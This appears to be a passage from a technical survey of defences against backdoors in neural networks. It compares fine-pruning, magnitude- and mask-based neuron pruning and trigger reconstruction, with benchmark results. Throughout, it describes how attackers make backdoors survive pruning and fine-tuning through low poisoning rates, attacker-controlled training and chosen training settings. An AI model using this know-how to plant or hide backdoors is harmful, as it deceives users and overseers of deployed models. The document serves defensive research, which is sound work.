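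A backdoor doesn't need neurons of its own. Liu and colleagues point out that a neuron that clean inputs also activate can signal the trigger by how strongly it responds, and that a backdoor could also work by suppressing such neurons. Ordinary poisoned training often seems to produce separate neurons that are dormant on clean inputs, but an attacker who controls the training can avoid this. Later attackers have designed backdoors to survive other kinds of pruning too.

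### Why they added fine-tuning

The obvious alternative to pruning is to fine-tune the network on clean data and hope that it forgets the backdoor. Dormant neurons are a problem for this approach because of how training updates weights. For a weight that carries input x into a ReLU neuron, the gradient (the slope that tells training which way to move the weight) is

gradient = error signal × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not) × x

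If a neuron is inactive on every clean example, the gradients for the weights leading into it are always zero, so fine-tuning on clean data doesn't change them. The weights leading out of the neuron don't change either, because their input is the neuron's activation, which is also zero. Clean fine-tuning can therefore leave a dormant backdoor intact.

Liu and colleagues combined pruning and fine-tuning in a method called fine-pruning. Pruning deletes the dormant neurons, and fine-tuning then restores the lost accuracy. The pruning-aware attack puts the backdoor on neurons that clean inputs activate, so pruning deletes only decoys, but fine-tuning can change the neurons that carry the backdoor. The table gives the attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Some starting figures differ by about a percentage point from those quoted for pruning alone, as they do in the original paper.

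| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.8%) |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 99.8% (97.4%) | 0% (97.8%) | 0% (97.7%) |
| Speech, ordinary | 77.0% (99.0%) | 43.5% (99.0%) | 2.0% (98.8%) |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 78.0% (98.8%) | 52.0% (98.8%) | 0% (98.6%) |
| Signs, ordinary | 99.1% (84.9%) | 92.1% (85.7%) | 28.8% (87.3%) |
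| Signs, pruning-aware | 89.9% (82.0%) | 41.9% (87.2%) | 36.6% (87.4%) |

The ordinary speech attack gives the strongest evidence for combining pruning with fine-tuning. Pruning alone left a 13% success rate and fine-tuning alone left 43.5%, while the two together left 2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the ordinary sign attack, most of the reduction came from pruning. Fine-tuning alone barely helped, and adding it to pruning lowered the success rate only from 35% to 29%.

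Some results don't fit the dormant-neuron explanation. Fine-tuning alone completely removed the ordinary face backdoor, although this was the network in which Liu and colleagues had shown the dormant neurons most clearly. Perhaps those neurons responded just enough to clean faces for training to change them, or perhaps changes in later layers were sufficient. Fine-tuning also worked slightly worse on the pruning-aware speech backdoor than on the ordinary one, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts. This result also contradicts Liu and colleagues' argument that an attacker who expects fine-tuning alone should choose the ordinary attack, though the argument holds for the signs. Combining pruning with fine-tuning was at least about as good as fine-tuning alone in all six rows, so the results support the recommendation to combine them better than they support the explanation.

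### How far the 2018 results reach

All three systems were convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and each had a single trigger. Liu and colleagues said they could not be sure the defence would work on other designs. They also did not test an attack designed to survive both pruning and fine-tuning, since the pruning-aware attack targets only the pruning step.

Liu and colleagues could not rule out a stronger attack. Fine-tuning starts from the weights that the attacker supplies and usually settles on a nearby solution, so an attacker might find starting weights for which that solution still contains the backdoor. They suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase the backdoor, but would also amount to training from scratch, which the customer wanted to avoid. Fine-tuning took from a few minutes to an hour in their experiments, while training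 AlexNet from scratch can take more than six days.

Later tests on other kinds of network have given mixed results. *CatBack* (2025) applied fine-pruning to two transformers (the design behind language models) that classify rows of tabular data, removing up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers and then fine-tuning for five passes over the data. In one model, SAINT, accuracy recovered but the attack success rate stayed high. In the other, the defence worked on small two-class datasets but failed on larger or multi-class ones. Researchers have also tried activation-based pruning on language models.

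The spare-capacity idea applies less well to "natural backdoors", patterns that can cause a consistent error in normally trained image networks even though no one poisoned the data. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that fine-pruning, with the accuracy loss kept below 2%, had almost no effect on one class of natural backdoors and only slightly weakened another. This makes sense if natural backdoors exploit features the network also uses on ordinary pictures, because the neurons involved would then be active on clean data.

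### Fine-pruning in later benchmarks

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fine-pruning was one of the three defences researchers most often compared their own with. They also found that over 73% of defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images, and that most tests used simple, visible triggers. Good results in these papers may therefore be weak evidence that a defence works on larger networks or against subtler attacks.

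The 2022 edition of *BackdoorBench*, a public test suite by Wu, Chen and colleagues, tested eight attacks against nine defences, including fine-pruning, under common settings. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned, most of the defences failed to remove backdoors from two common classifiers, PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. The exception was adversarial neuron pruning, which looks for neurons that cause many errors when disturbed.

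The later edition of *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 11,492 pairings of attack and defence. Most defences easily removed the BadNets backdoor, whose trigger is a small patch like the one Gu and colleagues used. They did much worse against Blended, which mixes a faint second image into the whole picture.

Fine-pruning's success also depended on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned. As the poisoned share rose from 0.1% to 10%, the attack success rate left after fine-pruning tended to rise at first and then drop sharply. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning step, using plain fine-tuning as their example. With 5% of the data poisoned, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning hardly changed the weights. With 10% poisoned, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed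 the weights enough to disturb the backdoor. An attacker who poisons less data can therefore leave a backdoor that is harder to remove. However, a network that already fits clean data well may resist fine-tuning even at 10%. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2023) offers this as a possible reason why plain fine-tuning failed against the Blended attack at that level.

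Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) re-ran part of the benchmark in *TARE*. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 and counted a backdoor as removed if its success rate fell to 5% or less. Fine-pruning removed BadNets from all 11 networks that carried it, but so did fine-tuning alone, so this result doesn't show that pruning helped. But when they tried fine-pruning, fine-tuning and a related method on 23 networks carrying four other backdoors, including Blended, only one of the 69 attempts succeeded. Fine-pruning therefore worked on at most one of those 23 networks.

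Even the BadNets result depended on the learning rate schedule. When Xu and colleagues trained the backdoored networks without gradually reducing the learning rate, as is usual, the same three methods removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 attempts, compared with 33 of 33 when the rate was reduced.

They also measured how fine-pruning affects accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. On networks trained with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 1.05 points. On the BadNets networks, accuracy rose by about 0.2 points, so testing only backdoored networks would have missed this loss. The loss also depends heavily on how much clean data the defender has. In another test on networks without a backdoor, accuracy fell by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 with all of it. Extra training can raise the accuracy of an undertrained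 network whether or not it has a backdoor, which may be why the sign detector in the 2018 study became more accurate after fine-pruning.

In *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024) tested 16 defences in 122,236 runs, across eight attacks, three datasets and four network designs, with between 2 and 100 clean images per class. None of the newer pruning methods improved on fine-pruning's median results. Fine-pruning usually worked, but it sometimes left the attack success rate high. FT-SAM and SAU, which change weights instead of deleting them, were more consistent but reduced accuracy on clean images more. As Dunnett and colleagues note, a defender without the trigger can't measure the attack success rate afterwards, and so can't tell whether fine-pruning has worked.

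Testing only the original trigger could mislead even a defender who has it. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) examined networks after two other defences, NAD and BAN, had apparently worked. After NAD, the original BadNets trigger succeeded on only 8.9% of images, but newly constructed triggers succeeded on 63.4%. After BAN, the figures were 11.7% and 80.9%. Some of the new triggers' success may not come from the planted backdoor, since researchers can also find working triggers in normally trained networks. Neither defence is fine-pruning, but most of the evidence for fine-pruning also comes from tests with the original trigger.

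## Are the weights that carry a backdoor small or large?

In most of the backdoored image classifiers that researchers have measured, the filters that carry the backdoor are relatively large, so magnitude pruning tends to keep them. Fine-pruning doesn't show whether these filters are large or small, because it ranks filters by activation. In *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024) found that most backdoor filters were larger than clean filters that contributed equally to accuracy on ordinary inputs.

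### Four kinds of filter

Li, Jiang and Yi measured a filter's size by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. To measure its use, they set the filter to zero and recorded how the network's loss changed:

clean loss change = clean loss without the filter − clean loss with it

backdoor loss change = backdoor loss without the filter − backdoor loss with it

The backdoor loss measures error on inputs that contain the trigger, counting the attacker's label as correct. If removing a filter raises this loss, the filter contributed to the backdoor. Small thresholds separate low values from high ones on each of the two measures, which sorts the filters into four kinds.

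| | Low backdoor loss change | High backdoor loss change |
|---|---|---|
| High clean loss change | Clean | Hybrid |
| Low clean loss change | Redundant | Backdoor |

Hybrid filters are possible because a filter contains many weights, and some can serve the backdoor while others serve the ordinary task. A 3×3 filter with 512 input channels, for example, has 4,608 weights. Removing a hybrid filter weakens the backdoor but also lowers accuracy. Deleting whole filters therefore cannot always remove the backdoor without harming the ordinary task, even if the defender knows the trigger.

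### Why backdoor filters are large

The explanation relies on weight decay, a common part of training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. A weight stays large only if it reduces the training error enough to offset the shrinking. In a clean network, a filter's norm should therefore rise with its clean loss change. A backdoored network learns both the clean task and the backdoor, so a filter's norm reflects its usefulness for both, while its clean loss change reflects only its usefulness for the clean task.

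Suppose a filter contains some weights that serve the ordinary task, with a norm of 3, and others that serve the backdoor, with a norm of 4. The whole filter has a norm of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so magnitude pruning ranks it with clean filters of norm 5, even though removing it reduces accuracy no more than removing a clean filter of norm 3. A filter of norm 4 that serves only the backdoor contributes nothing on clean inputs, but magnitude pruning still removes every clean filter with a norm below 4 first.

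Li, Jiang and Yi's evidence is a set of scatter plots for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, under six attacks. They say the pattern holds for most backdoor filters but give no count. Earlier work supports the same conclusion. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) defined a channel's trigger-activated change as the average difference between its output with and without the trigger. In a network with the BadNets backdoor, this change correlated strongly with a score calculated from the weights. *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization* then found a high correlation between the change and the norm of the weights under ten attacks.

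Backdoor filters become larger still when a network is trained on poisoned data with sharpness-aware minimisation, according to *Reliable Poisoned Sample Detection against Backdoor Attacks Enhanced by Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2024). This training method favours weights that still work well after small disturbances.

These measurements are all of whole filters, and a large filter can consist of small weights. A norm of 2 spread evenly over 4,608 weights gives each one a magnitude of about 0.03. Removing individual small weights should still tend to take a smaller share of the weights from larger filters. Suppose the weights in two filters of the same layer follow bell curves, and one filter has 1.5 times the norm of the other. A threshold that removes half the weights from the smaller filter removes only about 35% from the larger one. Li, Jiang and Yi did not test this kind of pruning,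 so their results do not show whether such a loss would disable a backdoor.

### Removing the largest filters

If backdoor filters are unusually large, a defender could reverse magnitude pruning and remove the largest ones. Channel Lipschitz pruning, the method that Zheng and colleagues proposed, comes close to doing this. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger can flip a network's answer only if some channels are very sensitive to it, so they looked for channels with a high constant. They used an upper bound that depends only on the weights:

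bound for channel k in layer l = σ(Wₖ) × σ(W⁽¹⁾) × … × σ(W⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)

Wₖ holds the channel's own weights, and the other matrices hold the weights of the earlier layers. σ is a matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch an input. For a neuron with a single row of weights, σ is the norm of that row. The factors for the earlier layers are the same for every channel in layer l, so only σ(Wₖ) affects the ranking. The defender removes each channel whose value exceeds the layer's average by more than u standard deviations. With an average of 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, the cut-off is 1.6.

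The method took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, it reduced the average attack success rate from 98.7% to 2.8% while lowering clean accuracy by only 0.7 points. Because the method uses only the weights and no data, this result is strong evidence that unusually large filters often carry the backdoor.

But the right cut-off varies between networks. Zheng and colleagues found that u = 9 was about right for the VGG-16 network but would not have worked on the others, and a defender without the trigger would not know which value to choose. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) uses a version of the rule with u = 1 as a baseline, applied to small modules added to models that handle pictures and text. If norms followed a bell curve, that setting would remove about 16% of the rows in each layer, compared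 with about 0.1% at u = 3.

A filter's raw norm can also be misleading. Many networks follow each convolution with batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's output. Doubling a filter's weights then doubles its norm but leaves the final output practically unchanged. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by merging the normalisation into the weights before scoring them. Li, Jiang and Yi use the norm of the filter itself, which an attacker could change without affecting what the network does.

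### Disturbing the network to find the backdoor

Other defences look for filters that behave unusually when the defender alters the network. *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (Wu and Wang, 2021) introduced one such defence, called adversarial neuron pruning. The defender multiplies each filter's weights and bias by factors between 0.6 and 1.4, searching for the factors that most increase the error on clean images. Under the same limits, backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of their wrong answers were the attacker's label, even though the images contained no trigger. Wu and Wang suggest that the rescaling can activate backdoor neurons that are normally dormant on clean images.

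The defender then learns a mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter by minimising

α × (clean loss) + (1 − α) × (clean loss under the worst rescaling)

with α set to 0.2, and removes the filters whose values end below 0.2. Using 500 clean images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, this reduced the attack success rate below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4.0% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by about 1.5 points. When Wu and Wang left out the rescaling, no mask value came close to zero, so training masks on clean images alone did not identify the backdoor.

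Later results were less consistent. In *Enhancing Fine Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness Aware Minimization*, the average attack success rate after adversarial neuron pruning was 30.1% across ten attacks, even with 5% of the training data available. It was 97.2% for SIG, an attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the image. A longer search for the worst rescaling can also make the defense less effective. Against the Blended attack, Wu and Wang reduced the success rate to 0.5% with one search step but only to 31.3% with ten, because the longer search made too many filters look sensitive.

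Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) altered the network more drastically in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*. They first trained the backdoored network to misclassify clean images until its accuracy fell to chance. The backdoor largely survived, and the network tended to give every image the attacker's label. They then froze the weights and learned one mask value per filter to recover accuracy on the same images. This lowered the mask values of filters that still served the backdoor, and they removed those filters from the original network.

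With 500 clean images, the method reduced the average attack success rate across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 from 96.3% to 5.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.2%. Against BadNets, removing 41 filters reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0.2%. The recovery step did not weaken the backdoor when Li, Lyu and colleagues used it without the unlearning step. They also report that the method works poorly when the attacker poisons 1% of the training data or less, and that it fails on small, efficient designs such as EfficientNet. For some attacks, using 10% of the training set as clean data instead of 1% reduced clean accuracy from nearly 90% to below 30%.

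### Comparing a filter's size with its use

Magnitude-based neuron pruning, the defence that Li, Jiang and Yi built on their finding, follows a similar sequence but adds terms for the size of the filters. Despite its name, it does not remove the smallest weights. It looks for filters that are large relative to their use on clean inputs, in four steps:

1. Clean suppression changes the weights θ to maximise L(θ) − μ‖θ‖², where L is the loss on clean images. This damages the ordinary skill and shrinks the weights that served it faster than those that serve the backdoor.
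2. Weight penalty freezes the suppressed network and chooses a mask value mᵢ between 0 and 1 for each filter to minimise L(m) + λ Σ wᵢmᵢ, where wᵢ is the filter's norm.
3. Clean preserving returns to the original network and chooses mask values between 1 and 2 to minimise L(m) − λ Σ wᵢmᵢ. This raises the values of filters that are critical for ordinary accuracy.
4. The defender adds each filter's two mask values and removes the filters with the lowest totals.

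The weight penalty grows with a filter's norm. With λ = 0.0005, as in the experiments, keeping a filter of norm 4 adds 0.002 to the total loss, so it is worth keeping only if removing it would raise the clean loss by more than 0.002. For a filter of norm 1, the threshold is 0.0005.

Clean preserving protects hybrid filters that the network needs for ordinary accuracy. Its size term, acting alone, would also raise the mask values of large backdoor filters. But at the settings Li, Jiang and Yi used, that term changes the mask value of a filter with norm 4 by only about 0.0002 per step, so the clean loss largely determines which mask values rise.

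They removed 30 filters from each network. Wu and Wang count 4,810 neurons in ResNet-18, one for each filter in its convolutional layers, so 30 filters are about 0.6% of the total.

Clean suppression also provides a test for whether a network has a backdoor. The defender ranks the filters by norm and by estimated clean loss change, and calculates Spearman's ρ, a measure of how well two rankings agree. The defender then repeats the calculation after clean suppression and takes the ratio

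ρ after suppression / ρ before suppression

Suppression should shrink the filters in a clean network at roughly equal rates and leave the agreement intact. In a backdoored network, the clean filters shrink while the backdoor filters stay large, so the agreement weakens. The test divides ρ after suppression by ρ before it, and a ratio of 0.2 or less counts as a sign of a backdoor. If ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.83 and the network passes. If ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the ratio is 0.1 and the test flags the network.

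The test's detection rate averaged 98.0% across six attacks, compared with 89.8% for the best of four existing methods. Its lowest rate was 92.5%, against an attack that generates a different trigger for each image. Li, Jiang and Yi do not give a separate false-alarm rate for clean networks, which a defender would need before relying on the test.

### How well the method works

Li, Jiang and Yi compared their defence with seven others on ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and six on a 12-class subset of ImageNet. Every method except channel Lipschitz pruning used 1% of the clean training data. The table gives the average attack success rate, with clean accuracy in brackets. Some averages in the paper do not match its individual results, so the figures here are recalculated from those results.

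| Defence | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% (92.9%) | 96.7% (89.6%) |
| Magnitude-based neuron pruning | 4.0% (92.2%) | 4.5% (88.7%) |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 5.8% (91.1%) | 6.1% (86.8%) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 14.3% (89.9%) | 16.4% (83.0%) |
| Channel Lipschitz pruning | 21.4% (88.5%) | 21.4% (82.2%) |
| Fine-pruning | 60.2% (84.4%) | 88.6% (80.8%) |
| NAD | 14.0% (88.1%) | 23.8% (81.6%) |
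| I-BAU | 21.7% (87.7%) | 24.2% (81.6%) |
| Neural Cleanse | 72.9% (91.4%) | 67.8% (84.0%) |

The last three defences retrain the network instead of pruning it. Magnitude-based neuron pruning had the best averages on both datasets, but most of its lead over reconstructive neuron pruning on CIFAR-10 came from two attacks, DFST and LIRA. On the other eight attacks, the average success rate was 1.3% after magnitude-based neuron pruning and 1.7% after reconstructive neuron pruning, so the terms for size added little protection there. The lead on DFST is also uncertain. Li, Jiang and Yi measured a success rate of 25.7% after reconstructive neuron pruning and 20.4% after their own method, but Li, Lyu and colleagues had reported 4.6% for reconstructive neuron pruning. Each team trained its own backdoored networks and tuned the defences separately, which may explain the difference.

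### When backdoor filters are not large

DFST and LIRA are also the clearest exceptions to the finding about size. In both attacks, the attacker controls the training instead of only adding poisoned images. Li, Jiang and Yi found that the resulting backdoor filters may have small norms, which makes them hard to tell from redundant filters. The weight penalty alone was enough against BadNets but could not fully remove these backdoors, so the researchers added clean suppression. Even the full method left attack success rates of 20.4% for DFST and 9.7% for LIRA.

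Tests of channel Lipschitz pruning give more direct evidence that backdoors can survive pruning when size no longer helps locate them. In the same tests, the success rate after pruning was still 58.8% for DFST, 60.6% for LIRA and 65.9% for FC, an attack that makes the backdoor's internal features overlap with clean ones. The average success rate for the other seven attacks was 4.1%.

Li, Jiang and Yi did not test whether plain magnitude pruning would remove small backdoor filters before it damaged ordinary accuracy.

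The argument about size also assumes that training used weight decay or something similar. Li, Jiang and Yi report a weaker link between a weight's size and its use in networks trained with little regularization of this kind, and in networks that had not finished training. A defender who downloads a network may not know how its supplier trained it, and a supplier who planted a backdoor could choose training settings that hide it.

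Backdoors are also harder to remove at low poisoning rates. When Li, Jiang and Yi poisoned 2,500 CIFAR-10 images with the BadNets trigger, their method cut the attack's success rate to 0.4% and lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point. With 250 poisoned images, 10.4% of attacks still succeeded and accuracy fell from 92.4% to 85.8%. The method did worse against a version of the attack that changes every class to the next one. With 250 poisoned images, that version's success rate fell only from 63.5% to 44.4%.

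### Learning a mask and its opposite

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2025) trains two opposing masks at once, without assuming that backdoor filters are large, dormant or sensitive. One mask should remove the backdoor and keep the network's ordinary skill, and its inverse should do the reverse. A learned selection value marks the few filters that either mask may remove, and the rest stay in both versions of the network.

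In training, the defender first finds filters that matter only to the ordinary task, then alters each clean image until the full network and the inverse-masked network make the same mistake on it. Because the inverse-masked network lacks important clean filters, these alterations tend to exploit the backdoor and can stand in for the unknown trigger. The defender then adjusts the masks until the pruned network classifies the altered images correctly, and repeats the process.

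Dunnett and colleagues tested the method on 288 combinations of attack, dataset, network and poisoning rate. The table shows the median attack success rate for each amount of clean data, with the median percentage reduction in clean accuracy in brackets. FT-SAM is a fine-tuning method.

| Defence | 2 images per class | 10 images per class | 100 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible masks | 5.6% (17.3%) | 4.7% (9.8%) | 4.2% (6.5%) |
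| Fine-pruning | 29.5% (3.2%) | 6.0% (6.2%) | 12.4% (0.4%) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4% (0.0%) | 25.2% (0.0%) | 16.7% (0.0%) |
| Reconstructive neuron pruning | 71.1% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) | 80.6% (0.0%) |
| FT-SAM | 4.6% (19.0%) | 4.8% (3.6%) | 3.3% (0.0%) |

Invertible masks removed backdoors much more reliably than the other pruning methods, but they also reduced clean accuracy more. With 100 images per class, FT-SAM did better on both measures. In a small test on vision transformers, the masks removed embedding dimensions instead of filters. The method worked against two attacks, but a third, whose trigger varies from image to image, still had a success rate of at least 67%.

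The result for reconstructive neuron pruning is far worse than the 5.0% in its original paper. About two thirds of the new tests fell under limitations that Li, Lyu and colleagues had already acknowledged. Half used efficient networks (EfficientNets or MobileNets), and a third of the rest used a 1% poisoning rate. The median loss of accuracy was zero, which suggests that the method often removed too little to affect either normal or backdoor behaviour.

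### No score works across all attacks

Trigger-activated change comes closest to measuring what a defender wants to know, but calculating it requires the trigger. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) found that the rankings from fine-pruning, channel Lipschitz pruning, adversarial neuron pruning and reconstructive neuron pruning often agreed poorly with trigger-activated change. *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation* (Li, Yu and Yi, 2024) found that the properties of backdoor neurons vary between attacks, networks and layers, but that these neurons tend to have strong connections to backdoor neurons in the previous layer. Scoring each filter separately would miss this pattern.

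When a defender has no data, an unusually large norm is the most useful clue to a backdoor planted by ordinary data poisoning in a convolutional classifier. With some clean images, the defender can use learned masks, which work against a wider range of attacks but reduce accuracy by an amount that depends on the number of images. Neither result is a reason to expect pruning the smallest weights to remove a backdoor before harming the network's normal performance.

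## Can extreme pruning expose a backdoor?

Extreme magnitude pruning has exposed backdoors in small image classifiers, but only for testers who had the network's training data. *Quarantine* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) removed more than 99% of the individual weights, smallest first. This left some subnetworks that had lost their accuracy on ordinary images but still gave the attacker's chosen label when the trigger was present. *Quarantine* then used these subnetworks to reconstruct the trigger.

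### Pruning in rounds

The procedure is iterative magnitude pruning, which Frankle and Carbin had used in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. Chen and colleagues applied it to backdoored networks as follows:

1. Train the network on the poisoned data.
2. Remove the 20% of the surviving weights with the smallest absolute values.
3. Reset the remaining weights to the values they had after three passes through the data, and return to step 1.

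Sparsity reaches about 99% after 21 rounds. Frankle and Carbin reset the weights at the end as well, but Chen and colleagues kept the trained weights so they could examine what the subnetwork had already learned.

Most of their backdoors used a grey or coloured 5×5-pixel patch in the upper right corner of the image. They added the patch to 1% of the training images and labelled those images as one target class. They also tried a "clean-label" attack, which leaves every label correct. They slightly distorted all the images of the target class to make the ordinary features harder to learn from, then added the patch.

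### What survived

Up to about 90% sparsity, clean accuracy and attack success stayed close to their original levels, so ordinary amounts of pruning neither removed the backdoor nor revealed it. *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (2023) found a similar result in a ResNet-18 classifier with 10% of its training data poisoned. Removing the smallest weights in a single round left attack success at 100% across the sparsities tested. Fine-tuning on the training data without the poisoned images lowered attack success, and worked better at 90% sparsity than on the full network.

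Beyond 90% sparsity, clean accuracy fell much faster than attack success. Backdoor filters often have large norms, which may help their weights survive magnitude pruning. Attack success eventually fell too, but at one extreme sparsity it rose sharply again while clean accuracy stayed low. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with the coloured patch, this happened when about 0.05% of the weights were left. The subnetwork had an attack success rate of 94.49% and a clean accuracy of 11.38%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among the ten classes. Chen and colleagues call such a subnetwork a "winning Trojan ticket".

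Those two percentages do not prove that the subnetwork recognises the trigger. A network that gave the attacker's answer to every picture, with or without the patch, would have a 100% attack success rate and 10% clean accuracy. Li, Lyu and colleagues saw backdoored networks fail in roughly this way during the unlearning step of reconstructive neuron pruning.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the subnetwork briefly on the poisoned data, and its attack success fell. They took this to mean that the backdoor lies mostly in the pattern of surviving connections. But fine-tuning kept that pattern and changed only the values of the weights, so the drop suggests that the values matter too. The pattern still seems to matter somewhat, since random pruning never produced a winning Trojan ticket.

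### Choosing the subnetwork

Without the trigger, a tester cannot see where attack success peaks. Chen and colleagues replaced it with a "Trojan score", which compares the pruned network φ with a copy φₖ fine-tuned for k steps, usually ten. They blended the weights of the two networks in varying proportions, which traces a straight line from one to the other, and looked for the blend with the highest error:

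Trojan score = max E(αφ + (1 − α)φₖ) − ½ [E(φ) + E(φₖ)], for α between 0 and 1

E is the share of images a network gets wrong. Suppose the pruned network gets 89% wrong, the fine-tuned copy 75%, and the worst blend of the two 90%. The first two average 82%, so the score is 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08. The tester calculates the score at each sparsity and picks the subnetwork with the highest score.

The idea is that a winning Trojan ticket is unstable. Chen and colleagues found that these subnetworks usually sit in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the error quickly. However, the score doesn't measure only this instability. If the error in the example had fallen from 89% to 75% with no bump in between, the score would still have been 0.07. A high score may therefore just mean that a little fine-tuning changed the network's accuracy a lot.

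The score's usefulness depends on how often its peak matches the peak in attack success. For the coloured patch, the score reliably identified the right subnetwork after seven or more steps of fine-tuning. For the clean-label attack, it missed the right subnetwork in three of ten runs. On networks trained without poisoned data, it wrongly indicated a peak in two of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to estimate these error rates well.

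Reconstructing the trigger can fail if the network is pruned to the wrong sparsity. Reconstruction from a less sparse version of the network with the coloured patch, which still had high clean accuracy, gave the wrong target class and a trigger that worked on only 8.6% of images.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The reconstruction adapts Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest change that pushes any image into a given class. A candidate trigger consists of a pattern δ and a mask z that marks where the pattern goes, so that an image x becomes

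x′ = (1 − z) · x + z · δ

For each class t, the tester adjusts z and δ to minimise

(average attack loss on x′ for class t) + γ · h(z, δ)

The attack loss is low when the network assigns x′ to class t. The term h penalises large or ragged triggers, and γ sets the strength of that penalty. This gives one trigger per class. A backdoor is a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need the smallest trigger. The tester measures each trigger's size as the sum of the absolute values in z · δ and picks the class with the lowest total as the suspected target.

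Chen and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 100 images of random noise instead of the usual clean images, and compared the triggers recovered from the unpruned network with those from the winning Trojan ticket. The table gives the attack success rate of each recovered trigger. An asterisk means the method identified the wrong target class.

| Network and data | Backdoor | From the unpruned network | From the pruned subnetwork |
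|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Grey patch | 71.4% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 48.0% | 99.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Clean-label | 9.6% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch, bottom left | 10.5%* | 86.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 33.6% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 13.0%* | 81.8% |
| DenseNet-100, CIFAR-10 | Coloured patch | 13.7% | 66.9% |
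| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Coloured patch | 13.8% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18, nine-class ImageNet subset | Coloured patch | 9.8%* | 98.7% |
| ResNet-20, faces of 1,283 people | Coloured patch | 6.2%* | 67.0% |

The subnetwork gave the right class and the better trigger in every row, but the triggers recovered from DenseNet-100 and the face recogniser still failed in about a third of attempts. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, both methods reached 100%, so pruning made no improvement.

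On ImageNet, pruning helped mainly by identifying the right class. When Chen and colleagues supplied the correct class, the trigger recovered from the unpruned network worked on 97.7% of images. All the success rates may be slightly inflated, because Chen and colleagues resized each recovered mask to match the area of the real trigger, which a defender would not know.

The quality of the starting images mattered much less after pruning. With the coloured patch, replacing the noise with ten clean images raised the unpruned network's result from 48.0% to 77.2%. The subnetwork's result was between 99.6% and 99.8% whether it started from noise, ten clean images or 100 clean images.

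The trigger sizes help show whether the subnetwork simply gives the attacker's answer to every image. If it did, it would need no trigger, but the smallest trigger found for the attacker's class, using 100 clean images, had a size of 40.4. This suggests that the subnetwork did respond to something in the picture. *Quarantine* also describes the winning Trojan ticket as needing the smallest trigger of all the networks compared, but this did not hold for DenseNet-100, where the trigger from the subnetwork had a size of 67.8, against 6.4 for the unpruned network.

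A useful detector must also avoid flagging clean networks. In a ResNet-20 trained on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the ten recovered triggers had sizes between 240 and 476 after pruning, and none was small enough to stand out. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single network.

### Does it work without clean data?

Chen and colleagues' claim that the method needs no clean training data is true only in the sense that nobody has to check the data for poison first. The reconstruction uses random noise instead of real images, but the earlier steps all use the training set. The tester retrains on it in every round, fine-tunes on it for the Trojan score, and needs images to measure the error. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 49,500 of the 50,000 training images are still unaltered.

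Someone who has only downloaded the weights cannot follow the procedure, because they have neither the training set nor the weights from after the third pass, which suppliers have little reason to publish. Retraining on their own clean data would not work either, because it contains no poisoned examples to preserve the backdoor from one round to the next.

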